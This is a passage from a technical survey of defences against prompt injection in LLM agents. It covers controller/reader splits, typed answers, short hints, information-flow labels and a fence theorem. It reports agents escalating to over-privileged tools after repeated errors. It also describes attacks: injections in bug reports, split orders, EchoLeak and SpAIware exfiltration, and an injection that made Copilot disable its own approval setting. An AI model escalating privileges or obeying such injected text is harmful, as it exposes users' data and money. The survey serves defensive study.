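| Kimi K2.5 | 21.0% | 18.0% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 2.6% | 1.5% | 7.9% |

The last column matters more for an escalation attack, because a compromised reader can fail any number of times. A controller that escalates only after two or three failures is therefore still vulnerable. Kimi K2.5 looks much worse by this measure than by its early-escalation rate. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet still have low rates, but each is several times, or nearly several times, its early-escalation rate.

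In most scenarios, Claude 4.6 Sonnet tried each low-privilege tool once, then stopped and reported the failure, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. The benchmark counts these runs as incomplete, and Claude completed only 19.9% of its scenarios. The equivalent for the invoice assistant would be to put an unclear invoice on hold, which is what a defender wants after repeated failures.

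### What reduces it

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to use the minimum necessary permissions and to retry at the same privilege level before escalating. When Yang and colleagues added this to the agent's general instructions, it made fewer over-privileged choices, but the effect weakened as failures accumulated. Using the same instruction, Parkinson and colleagues found that early escalation fell from 38.4% to 9.9% for Qwen3.5-397B, and from 56.6% to 29.8% for Qwen3-8B. Escalation at any point did not fall for Qwen3-8B, which only kept using the low-privilege tools for longer before escalating.

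General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a method that trains agents to refuse harmful requests. On a separate benchmark of harmful tasks, the score for harmful behaviour dropped from 67.4% to 10.5% for one model and from 41.9% to 6.7% for the other. On ToolPrivBench, however, over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% for the first model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% for the second. This is probably because the user's request in ToolPrivBench is harmless, so the agent has nothing to refuse and must instead notice that its chosen means are excessive.

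Training aimed directly at the problem did better. Yang and colleagues first fine-tuned three small models on examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning, in which a run earned 1 point for finishing the task with low-privilege tools only and lost 1 point for using a high-privilege tool too early. Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices fell to 27.0%, and the other two models' rates ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and tool use stayed within about 4% of their earlier values.

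In this training, a run also earned 0.3 points if the agent tried every low-privilege tool before using a high-privilege one. This teaches a model that enough failures justify escalation. That is reasonable when no attacker is causing the errors, since an agent that has exhausted the normal options may need a more powerful tool, but a compromised reader can produce as many failures as the rule requires.

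Parkinson and colleagues tried a different remedy. They told the agent how powerful each tool is by adding a label to its description, with a class (read, write or administer) and a score from 1 to 10. Early escalation fell most for Qwen3.5-397B, by 19.3 percentage points. To check whether the content of the labels mattered, they also tested labels in the same style that gave each tool's typical response time. Those labels did not reduce early escalation on any model and significantly increased it on two.

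On most models, however, the privilege labels mainly delayed escalation. When Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article without the labels, it tried one low-privilege tool, got an error and escalated to a high-privilege tool. With the labels, it tried all three low-privilege tools, got an error from each and then used the same high-privilege tool. With the labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. Across all scenarios, the labels cut this model's early escalation by 19.3 points and raised its later escalation by 15.1.

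The next table gives the share of scenarios in which each model used a high-privilege tool at any point.

| Model | No remedy | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 70.4% | 66.7% | 71.7% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | 85.5% | 74.4% | 67.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
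| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The combination is clearly worth using, but five of the eight models still escalated in more than a third of scenarios with it. Llama's improvement is overstated, because with the labels it called non-existent tools more often and completed far fewer tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2 escalated more often with labels alone, partly because, before the labels were added, it had ended many runs without calling any tool.

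Wrong labels could also mislead an agent. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers on the two small Qwen models, most of the reduction in early escalation remained. That is reassuring if a designer makes occasional mistakes, but it also means that a model can follow a wrong label, so labels need to come from a source that an attacker cannot edit. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels complement enforcement outside the model but cannot replace it.

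### From tools to answer formats

These results may not fully apply to a controller that chooses answer formats, partly because the errors it faces can be deliberate. In ToolPrivBench, errors are scripted and innocent, and a second call to a low-privilege tool always succeeds. A compromised reader can fail on every retry, so remedies that worked by encouraging retries would probably help less against it. The safe response to persistent failure is to stop, but an agent gets little credit for stopping in a benchmark that measures completed tasks.

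Models may also be more likely to choose wide answer formats than powerful tools. The high-privilege tools in ToolPrivBench have names and descriptions that reveal what they do, such as forcing an entry or bypassing validation, whereas a request for a short explanation looks like an ordinary follow-up question. A model that avoids an administrator's tool might therefore still ask for free text. A designer could label answer formats with their width, much as Parkinson and colleagues labelled tools with their privilege, but nobody seems to have tested this.

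The controller may also have a better reason to widen the format, because a richer answer about a blurred invoice can be useful. In ToolPrivBench, by contrast, a high-privilege tool is never necessary, so using one is always a mistake. These differences suggest that controllers might widen formats more readily than they escalate to powerful tools. This is only a guess, and they might do so less readily if they have convenient alternatives, such as a button that sends the invoice to a clerk.

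All the tools in ToolPrivBench are simulated, and the agents chose from only six of them over five turns. A real agent may have hundreds of tools, longer tasks and errors that are harder to interpret. The rerun tested each condition once, with one order of tools, so it cannot separate small effects from chance variation between runs.

Newer models may behave differently as well. Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft their privilege labels, but they tested the older Claude 4.6 as an agent. Newer or larger models may still have the problem, though. In the rerun, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B escalated much more often than Llama 3.1 8B, which is far smaller.

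A direct test would not be difficult to build. The controller would choose among a few answer formats and could also put a document on hold. A script that always returns "cannot tell" could play the compromised reader, so the test would not need a successful injection. Researchers could compare three cases: clear documents, documents that an honest reader cannot interpret, and documents given to the script. The main result would be how often the controller widens the format, and after how many failures. Researchers would need to measure separately whether a hostile message in the wider format changes the controller's actions.

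## How much more can an attacker do through a wider channel?

Software repair shows the effect of a wider channel most clearly, because researchers have tested it with no channel, typed answers and short text. Typed answers stopped every injection in the tests but lost about a third of the repairs. Short text avoided that loss but let a few attacks through.

### What typed answers cost

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in an undefended version and a version with a reader limited to typed answers, and attacked both.

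The shopping agent searched a simulated store for a product that matched a user's request. The attacker added an injection to one review of the right product to make the agent buy something else. In the defended version, the controller saw review scores instead of the reviews.

The calendar agent arranged a meeting by email with a person who tried to extract private details from the user's calendar. In the defended version, a reader model turned the emails into a list of time slots from a fixed set and stored the meeting description as an opaque value. A separate model that never saw the emails wrote the replies.

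The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark built from public software projects. Each injection was an instruction to create an unrelated file. In the defended version, a planning model that never sees the bug report writes three repair plans from the reader's list of suspicious places in the code. A judge that has seen the report then picks one by number. The controller gets a plan in ordinary English, but the judge's choice adds only log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of untrusted influence.

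| Agent | Model | Task success, undefended | Task success, typed answers | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, typed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The zeros are expected, since the design keeps the attacker's text from reaching the controller. The attacks were fixed messages written as orders to an agent, so they did not test how well the defended versions resist an attacker who tries to cause false scores or false file numbers.

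Typed answers caused no measurable loss in the first two cases because the useful information fits the types. A meeting time is an item on a list, and a reviewer's opinion reduces fairly well to a score. But a bug report often explains what the software should have done, which no category or line number can express. Jacob and colleagues attribute the lost repairs to this missing context. They also had to test extensively on a separate set of bugs to settle on a form for the answers.

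The undefended agent fixed 123 of the 180 bugs and the defended one fixed 81. To recover some of those 42 lost repairs, a designer will probably want to let the reader add a sentence of explanation when the typed answer is not enough. A compromised reader could use this exception at any time, as it can with the invoice assistant, even though most bug reports contain no attack and the 81 successful repairs would never need it.

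### What short hints restore

Twin Agent, designed by Hu and colleagues, always allows text, but only a little at a time. The reader sees the untrusted content and everything the controller has done so far. At each step, it works out what it would do next and sends a hint only if the controller lacks a fact it needs. The idea comes from data compression, where a sender can save space by transmitting only the difference from what the receiver already has.

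The software truncates or blocks any hint over the length limit. A detector, a language model with a short instruction, screens each hint for injections. The controller's instructions describe the hints as untrusted background information.

Hu and colleagues tested the design on 232 bugs from SWE-bench Lite, on AgentDojo, and on 60 customer-management and finance tasks from the benchmark in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026). The attacks in this table were not adapted to the defence.

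| Benchmark and model | Hint limit, characters | Task success, undefended | Task success, Twin Agent | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Twin Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 61.2% | 62.5% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 200 | 61.9% | 62.9% | 41.5% | 0.1% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, GPT-5.2 | 100 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| DecodingTrust-Agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | 96.7% | 93.3% | 26.7% | 3.3% |

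The hints preserved almost all of the agents' usefulness. CaMeL, which plans before it reads anything untrusted, completed only 30.9% of the AgentDojo tasks with the same model, although Hu and colleagues gave it fewer retries than usual to save money. With the hints, success on AgentDojo fell from 90.5% to 66.7% in the Slack setting but rose in the other three, so the average obscures one large loss. On DecodingTrust-Agent, 3.3% represents only two tasks.

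The software repair results can be compared because they are all for GPT-5.2 on bugs from SWE-bench Lite, though the two studies used different subsets.

| What the reader may send | Bugs fixed | Bugs fixed by the undefended agent on the same subset |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 61.2% |
| Typed answers | 45.0% | 68.3% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 62.5% | 61.2% |

Some of the gap between the last two rows may come from timing rather than free text. The typed reader reports once, before the repair begins, whereas Twin Agent's reader can respond to each new step. Neither study tested a reader that follows the controller's progress and sends typed answers, which would be worth trying before free text.

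Hu and colleagues also varied the limit from 50 to 200 characters on software repair. Task success and attack success both rose with the limit. The size of this trade-off is less clear than its direction, because they charted the results without listing the values and measured task success on only 20 bugs, so one extra repair changes the success rate by 5 percentage points. At limits of 50 and 100 characters, the agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended one.

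### Do strong models resist short injections?

Twin Agent depends on the assumption that short injections rarely work. Hu and colleagues tested this on software repair with an attacker who knows the design. An attacking model wrote messages of up to 100 characters for the controller and revised them over 100 rounds, using the controller's responses as feedback. A separate injection in the bug report told the reader to pass on a message word for word, and the reader did so every time.

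None of the messages succeeded when the researchers tested them on the controller for a single step. Over whole tasks, the controller made the attacker's change in 11 of 232 cases (4.7%). Much of this resistance came from the detector, which let at least one hostile hint through in 57 tasks. The controller made the attacker's change in 11 of those (19%). In most of the others, it checked the hint against the code and then found the real bug.

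The researchers repeated the 11 tasks five times each, and no attack succeeded. They conclude that the failures were random, which seems reasonable. But if every run had a 4.7% chance of failing, 55 safe runs in a row would happen about 7% of the time, so the repeats do not show that the rate is lower. An attacker can exploit even random failures by filing more than one bug report. At 4.7% each, 15 independent reports give a 51% chance of at least one success.

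In the failure they describe in detail, the hint falsely stated that a file would not load because a certain piece of text was missing from the end. The controller investigated over several steps and eventually added the text, as the attacker wanted. The hint contained no order, so a detector that looks for commands would find little in it, and the controller had a plausible reason to act on it.

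The undefended agents provide plainer evidence against the assumption. The injections that succeeded in 97.0% of runs on GPT-5.2 were about 125 to 140 characters long. The injection that Jacob and colleagues used had a 98.9% success rate on the same model and was about 170 characters long. All would fit within the 200-character limit that Hu and colleagues used for AgentDojo. The comparison is not quite fair to Twin Agent, because those injections arrived inside the bug report, which the undefended agent treats as its assignment. It still suggests that the warning and the detector matter at least as much as the length limit. Hu and colleagues found the same when they tested the two measures separately. Each improved security, and the combination worked best.

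Newer models may resist better, but the trend is uneven. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections in many kinds of content, measured attack success rates of 26.3% against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. In one suite of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that includes legal work, attacks succeeded 66.2% of the time against GPT-5.2 and 9.5% against Claude Opus 4.6, each running in its own developer's agent software. Hu and colleagues recorded only 10.0% for undefended GPT-5.2 on their tasks from the same benchmark, so a low rate in one setting does not reliably predict a low rate in another.

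*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition with 464 participants and over 271,000 attempts. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability.

These rates are not specific to short injections, and some tests exclude tight length limits by design. For *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security firm Gray Swan placed injections only where an attacker could write text of any length. A low success rate in such a test suggests that short messages rarely work either, since the attacker was free to use them, but a high rate does not show whether a short message would have been enough. The direct evidence on short messages therefore comes mostly from one research group, one main model and two attack goals, and it shows that they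 work occasionally.

### How narrow answers add up

A typed channel can be wider than a short text channel. The bug-fixing reader of Jacob and colleagues chooses one of 52 bug categories and one of three repair sizes, which takes log₂(52 × 3), or about 7.3 bits. For each suspicious place, it then gives a file number, one of eight roles, a first line and a last line. In a project with 2,048 files of up to 1,024 lines each, one place carries

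11 + 3 + 10 + 10 = 34 bits.

Twenty places carry 680 bits, so the whole answer has about 687. A 100-character hint has 657.

The reader decides how many places to list, so Jacob and colleagues cap every list at "some small upper bound". Language models can recognise messages in unusual encodings, so the controller might find an instruction in a list whose entries are meant only as places in the code. An attacker has room to try this in a long list, but very little in a list of three or four places.

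Bits also add up across separate requests, so if each answer carries *w* bits and the controller asks *k* times, the reader can send up to *kw* bits. Twin Agent limits each hint but not the number of hints, so a compromised reader in a 30-step repair could send 3,000 characters, or roughly 500 words. An honest reader would stay silent at most steps because it follows instructions not to repeat itself, but a compromised one can ignore them.

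A controller may put together an order that has been split into pieces. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks using incomplete pieces of an order succeeded 61.4% of the time on average across seven models, compared with 32.8% for a similar attack that kept the order whole. Some also worked when the pieces arrived in separate tool results. The pieces were free text, so this is better evidence about many short hints than about many numbers. The adaptive attack on Twin Agent also fits the pattern, since its messages never worked in a single step but sometimes did over a whole task, where the reader could send them again.

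Short text can also direct an agent to longer text. *OTora* (2026), a study of attacks that waste an agent's effort, describes a short trigger that leads the agent to longer material the attacker has placed elsewhere. A length limit therefore protects a controller only if everything else the controller can read is trustworthy, including the whole code repository in software repair.

### False answers of the right type

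Unlike the text and codes discussed so far, which might carry an order, false values do harm while the controller does exactly what its designer intended. If the invoice reader falsely answers "yes" to whether an invoice belongs to an approved category, the controller pays it. That answer carries 1.58 bits, and a narrower channel would not prevent the payment.

The two harms have different limits. Let *A* be the set of answers that a format allows, and *h(a)* the harm done if the controller acts as designed on answer *a* when it is false. The most that a false answer can do is

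max *h(a)*, over all *a* in *A*.

If a channel allows only three answers, a designer can check each one. A channel that carries an amount and a date allows 36.5 million combinations, but the designer can still see that the worst case is one payment of the largest permitted amount. If the attacker can give the controller instructions, the worst case is the most harm that the controller's tools can do when used in any order.

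The difference between these limits is the attacker's gain from escalating. It is small if the assistant can only make single payments to known suppliers. If the assistant can also change suppliers' bank details, the attacker can steal much more through free text than through any false "yes".

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) introduced the name *branch steering* for one form of the false-value attack. The controller writes a plan with branches before it sees any untrusted content, and the attacker supplies data that sends the agent down a harmful branch. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that this attack is limited to the plan's existing branches, because untrusted data cannot add new ones.

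*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) measured how often branch steering works against agents that operate websites. Its benchmark has 101 tasks, from bank transfers to adjusting doses of medicine. On the 74 attack cases that ordinary agents could also run, the attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against a standard agent and 89.5% against one split into a planner and a reader. The split is very effective against new instructions but made little difference here. In the cases where the attacker changed only the value in a field, and not the action or its destination, both agents failed 96% of the time.

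Zingrillo and colleagues then added limits for each branch, such as which sites it may contact and which values a field may take. The planner sets these limits before the agent sees any untrusted content, and ordinary code enforces them. Attack success fell to 0%, and without attacks the agent kept 97% of the split agent's task success. The benchmark counts an attack as successful only when the harmful action breaks the limits for its branch, so it would miss a false value that stays within them. The result therefore shows that the limits held, but how useful that is depends on how tight they are.

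*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) gives an example of a limit that is too loose. In AgentDojo's banking setting, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. A list of approved payees blocks that payment, but not an injection that pays an approved biller twice. With the invoice assistant, an approved supplier could gain in the same way from a false "yes" on a duplicate invoice. To catch this, the guard would have to compare each payment with the company's record of paid invoices.

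The shopping agent's median also limits the effect of false values, but how much depends on the number of reviews. With 101 reviews, an attacker needs 51 dishonest ones to control the median, but with five reviews, three are enough. An invoice normally has only one source, the person who wants the money.

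## Can a design rule the attack out?

A design can rule the attack out if whoever writes a document cannot influence how much the controller will accept from it. Several designs meet this condition, but each leaves some tasks unfinished that an escalating agent could have completed. The idea comes from research on information flow, which studies where a program's data comes from and what it can affect.

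### Who may decide to trust more

Under the strictest information-flow rules, secrets cannot affect anything an outsider can see, and untrusted data cannot affect anything important. Useful programs cannot follow these rules completely. For example, a login page reveals whether a password guess was right, and an invoice assistant pays an amount that a stranger wrote down. Researchers therefore study two kinds of exception. *Declassifying* data means releasing a secret on purpose, and *endorsing* data means treating untrusted data as trusted.

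Zdancewic and Myers (2001) proposed a limit on declassifying, called *robust declassification*. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* summarizes it as requiring that an attacker who interferes with the program learn no more than one who only watches. Suppose the invoice assistant tells each supplier when to expect payment, as the company intends. If a supplier can write a sentence in its invoice that makes the assistant add a rival's prices to the message, the supplier learns more by interfering than by watching, and the assistant breaks the rule.

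Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) added a limit called *transparent endorsement*, which forbids endorsing data that depends on secrets hidden from the party vouching for the data. Suppose the reader sees the company's confidential spending limits as well as the invoice, and the supplier has used the invoice to request the largest amount those limits allow. The reader returns a number in the correct format. If the controller accepts it as the supplier's price, the supplier has charged an amount it could not have known. The simplest remedy is to show the reader only the invoice.

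Escalation resembles endorsement because the controller starts accepting text it would have refused a moment earlier. The principle that untrusted input should not influence the decision to trust more of it carries over well, though this is an analogy, since neither paper is about answer formats.

The invoice assistant breaks this principle. It widens the format after "cannot tell" but not after "yes", so the reader's answer determines whether the format widens. That decision would still depend on readers' answers if the assistant waited for a third failure or asked a second reader. Even a program that measures the scan's sharpness is not fully independent, because the supplier made the scan and can blur it.

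The company's own records are a better basis. The assistant could look up the sender before it opens the invoice, allow free text from long-standing suppliers and refuse it from everyone else. This satisfies the principle but does not make free text harmless, because an attacker who takes over a long-standing supplier's email account can send it from the start.

Any escalation triggered by the reader's failure therefore breaks the principle, however cautiously the trigger is set. A designer can either give up such escalations or limit the damage they can do.

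### Formats fixed in advance

A design can set every question and answer format before the agent reads any untrusted text. A planner writes them using only the user's request, and an ordinary program then asks the questions.

The questions also have to stay the same whatever the answers are, because a reader that keeps failing can still work its way down a list of approved formats. For example, the invoice assistant could always ask for the category, amount and date together. That answer carries about 27 bits, and the assistant would then decide based on whatever it received.

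A reader confined to a fixed format can still give false answers, which can do a lot of harm if they control access to secrets. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* illustrates this with Tensor Trust, an online game in which each player protects an account with a prompt that contains a secret code. The model decides whether a visitor has given the right code. Players tried one 18-character input, which was just a claim to be the correct password, on 77 accounts whose prompts otherwise worked properly. It opened 43 of them, which had 36 different codes between them.

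The same paper describes a customer-service agent with this fault. Its reader sees a customer's credential and an incoming email, and answers whether the email contains the credential. An email that only claims to come from a verified customer can get a "yes", and that one bit is enough to make the agent send out the order details.

The fix is to stop showing the reader the real credential. The reader extracts whatever credential the email contains, and ordinary code compares it with the real one. Similarly, the invoice assistant can have the reader extract an order number, which a program looks up. This is safer than showing the reader the company's orders and asking whether the invoice matches one.

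### Passing the explanation on unread

When the useful answer is a sentence, the controller can pass it to the user as an opaque value. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, built an agent this way and added what they call guardrails, which check for untrusted data that is about to affect a privileged operation.

The guardrails matter because data can do harm without containing an injection. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it. If the search returns a guide from a fake repository, the agent runs the attacker's commands because the user told it to follow the guide. A clerk faces a similar risk if the invoice assistant sends them an unread explanation that the supplier has changed banks.

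Displaying an opaque value can also leak data. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* models, an email made the assistant put an image in its answer. The image's web address contained the user's data. Fetching the image sent the data from the user's software through a permitted Teams address, which forwarded it to the attacker. An invoice assistant should therefore display explanations as plain text, without images or automatic links.

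### Stopping

The assistant can also stop at the first "cannot tell" and put the invoice on hold. The reader still affects the outcome, but its failure now reduces trust instead of increasing it. Girrens and Wang's SPA takes this approach, ending a request after any failed stage.

The notice that the supplier receives can leak information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example called Permission Probe, in which a user's secret setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool. An injection makes the agent try the tool, and an attacker who can see the refusal learns the setting even though the tool never ran. The invoice assistant can avoid most of this leakage by sending every supplier the same receipt, whether or not the invoice is on hold, though a long delay will still reveal something.

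### Labels that track trust

Another approach lets the controller read the explanation but takes away its dangerous tools. This requires the software to track what the controller has read, which is the purpose of information-flow labels.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, labels messages, actions, tool calls and their results. Each label records whether the content is trustworthy and how confidential it is. A result that draws on several sources takes the lowest trust and the highest confidentiality among them. Before any consequential action, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. For example, a policy can block payments once the supplier's explanation is in the controller's context. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo.

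Labels can be coarser than this. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that labels each agent, tool and database once, before the system runs, and then tracks the path of information between them. In a smart home, a rule could block any path from guests' messages to the tool that opens the front door. A rule can also have the system ask the user instead of blocking the path.

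Labels on data can miss information that leaks through an agent's choice of what to send. Dongol shows this with an agent called Tagged Branch. Its reader sees the user's private notes and an email from the attacker. The software labels the reader's answer as private and will not send it out. But the plan sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so either message passes the label check. If an injection makes the reader's answer depend on the notes, the attacker learns one bit about them.

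An invoice assistant could have the same fault. Suppose it asks the supplier for a clearer copy when the reader answers "cannot tell", and otherwise sends a receipt. If the reader can see the company's spending limits, an injection can make it answer "cannot tell" only when the limit is above £10,000. A request for a clearer copy, which is a harmless standard message, then tells the supplier that the limit is above that amount. CaMeL's strict mode, which also labels values with the conditions that controlled them, is designed to close this gap, but Dongol does not model that mode.

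### The fence theorem

Dongol uses a definition called *relative security* to determine how much taking tools away from an agent protects against leaks. This definition compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same guard, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content.

A leak is a pair of runs *r₁* and *r₂* with different secrets in which the attacker sends the same content but sees different results:

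Act(*r₁*) = Act(*r₂*) and Obs(*r₁*) ≠ Obs(*r₂*).

Here Act is the content the attacker sends and Obs is what the attacker sees. The agent is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak the difference between those secrets, possibly in response to other content from the attacker. The definition therefore accepts disclosures the user intended. If Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who uses an injection to get the calendar gains nothing beyond what a genuine request would provide, but one who gets her password-reset code does, because no email makes the reference agent send it.

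A *fence* is a guard that revokes a set of tools when the agent first reads untrusted content. By the fence theorem, an agent with a fence is relatively secure if the fence revokes every tool an injection can call and no trusted input restores any of them. This holds for every plan, even if the attacker chooses which content the model obeys and when.

The proof matches each step of the real agent to the reference agent's behavior. There is no injection in the model's input before the first untrusted read, and the guard denies every injected call after it. A denied call has no visible effect, so the reference agent can wait while it happens, and the attacker sees the same messages from both agents. Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the result.

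A restriction must take effect before the agent reads untrusted content. If the plan removes the sending tool only after reading an email, an injection in that email can first make the agent send whatever it already has in memory. Similarly, a cap on the number of calls works in Dongol's Budget First, where the plan uses up the cap before the untrusted read, but fails in Budget Race, where an injection uses it first.

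The theorem also depends on how the agent runs.

| Assumption | What it means for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| A trusted program runs a fixed plan | The model cannot skip or change the plan's steps |
| Every call and read goes through the guard | The model has no other route to the bank or the inbox |
| The guard acts before content arrives | The payment tool is gone before the model sees the explanation |
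| Denials are silent | The supplier cannot see a failed payment attempt |
| The attacker cannot see internal steps | Showing text to a clerk does not load a supplier's image |
| A new session erases what the model kept | No memory of an invoice survives into the next session |
| The attacker cannot write to trusted sources | Suppliers cannot edit the list of approved suppliers |

Each injection must also be a single tool call, and the model must follow injections on a schedule that does not depend on secrets or the guard's responses. The attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The threat model excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

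### Giving the tools back

An assistant that handles one invoice after another needs its payment tool restored each time. Dongol shows the danger of this with an agent called Stale Loop, which each day reads a confidential report, posts it to Alice's own workspace, and then shows her an email. Reading the email revokes the sending tool, and the next day's report restores it. But the first email is still in the model's context, so on the second day the model follows the email's instructions and sends the new report to the attacker.

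The remedy is to start a fresh session for each round, with an empty context, and to restore the tools only then. The theorem extends to this design. For a loop that never ends, it also requires that the model cannot go on obeying injections forever without returning to the plan. (A user's approval can also permit a call after an untrusted read. Dongol finds that this is safer when it covers one exact call than when it covers a tool.)

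A fresh session must not carry over an attacker's instructions from an earlier one. In an attack called SpAIware, a web page or document made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory. Clearing the conversation did not help, because later conversations loaded the instruction from memory. The model obeyed it by displaying images whose web addresses contained the user's messages. Dongol's fix is to treat the memory as untrusted, so that loading it revokes the tools just as reading a web page does.

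### What the fence proves about unwanted payments

Someone who sends a hostile invoice usually wants money, and relative security does not cover an unwanted payment that reveals no secret. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, a later paper by the same author, therefore defines *relative integrity*. Roughly, whenever untrusted content can change what the agent does, the reference agent must be able to produce the same sequence of trusted inputs and actions, possibly from different untrusted content.

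The paper's example is an agent that should pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An instruction in the invoice to change the payee to Mallory does not break relative integrity, because an invoice that named Mallory as payee would have the same effect. Relative integrity is broken if the instruction is to make an additional payment of £1,000 to Mallory, since the reference agent makes only one payment. An instruction to delete Bob's email also breaks it. To prevent the change of payee, a company has to put a check on payees into the plan.

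The paper proves that a fence also gives relative integrity, under essentially the same assumptions. The fence also gives *relative robustness*, a stricter property that requires the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both the leak and the actions. Relative robustness excludes the customer-service agent that accepted a false claim of identity, which relative security and relative integrity both allow, because one email works against every customer, whereas an honest check requires a different credential for each.

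The general result doesn't cover queries to a reader. A fence blocks calls that an injection adds, but a false answer from the reader can still reach a call the plan already included. Agents with a separate reader therefore need their own proofs.

Some defences prevent only one kind of harm. An agent that may fetch only a single approved web address cannot leak a secret by putting it in the address, so the paper finds that relative security holds against the attacks it models. But an injection can still make the agent fetch that address when the user didn't ask for it, so relative integrity fails.

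The guard's settings also need protection. In a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, the agent needed approval to run commands but could freely edit project files, including one with a setting that turned approvals off. An injection made the agent change that setting and then run a command. An agent with a reader would have a similar flaw if the controller could edit the list of permitted answer formats.

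### Applying the theorem to wider formats

Neither paper by Dongol models a controller that widens a format after a failure, so extending the fence theorem to that case is an inference. The theorem fits an invoice controller that is an ordinary program and uses a model for some steps, but it excludes any agent whose model chooses every call, because such an agent has no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow. A guard can still take away that agent's payment tool, but the proof does not cover this case.

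Dongol also shows that an agent needs no fence if nothing that enters the model's context can act as an instruction, because it then takes exactly the same steps as the reference agent. Typed answers are one way to meet this condition, so the invoice assistant could keep its payment tool while it receives only categories, amounts and dates. A 200-character explanation could act as an instruction, so the guard should revoke the payment tool before delivering one.

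Once fenced, the controller can use the explanation to choose a clerk or draft a note, but it cannot pay. A fresh session would restore the payment tool but erase the explanation. The software could carry a short result into the new session, such as a category from the approved list. But the fenced controller is in the same position as a reader, because it has seen a stranger's text, has no dangerous tools, and may give a false answer. The supplier gains little more than it would have from a false answer to the first question.

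The company may not gain much either, because the original reader already had the whole invoice and could have reasoned about it at length before picking a category. Letting a fenced controller read an explanation is worthwhile mainly if the controller has information the reader lacks, such as what work each supplier usually does. In that case, its answer should not reveal anything confidential to the supplier.

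### The cost in lost tasks

Security proofs do not measure how much a design reduces task completion. As Dongol points out, a guard that denies every call trivially meets the definition of relative security, so designers have to test task completion separately. The available tests use different tasks and measures, so their results cannot be used to rank the designs.

| Design | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
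| Fixed, typed answers | Bug fixing, by Jacob and colleagues | 45.0% fixed, compared with 68.3% undefended |
| Opaque values and guardrails | AgentDojo, by Kim and colleagues | 55.67% on a combined score for security and usefulness, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary agent |
| Stopping after errors | Tool choice, by Parkinson and colleagues | 19.9% completed by Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which usually stopped when a retry would have worked |
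| Labels, with policy checks off | AgentDojo, by Costa and colleagues | 6.3% lower task completion than a basic agent |
| Fence at the first untrusted read | AgentDojo bill payment, modelled in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* | The honest bill stays unpaid |

The figure for labels covers only the extra complexity of hiding and revealing data. With policy checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, presumably one under the same checks. This suggests that hiding data lets the agent complete some tasks that the policy would otherwise block, because the controller's context stays trusted for longer.

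Kim and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against their agent, so the remaining 44% or so should be tasks the agent failed to complete. An undefended agent would have failed some of these too. The number of tasks completed also depends on the details of the design. In tests by Ji and colleagues, an earlier system that isolates applications from one another completed up to 34% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, while their own labels caused almost no loss. Their benchmarks contain fewer tasks in which a stranger's text has to guide the next step, the kind that a strict policy hinders most.

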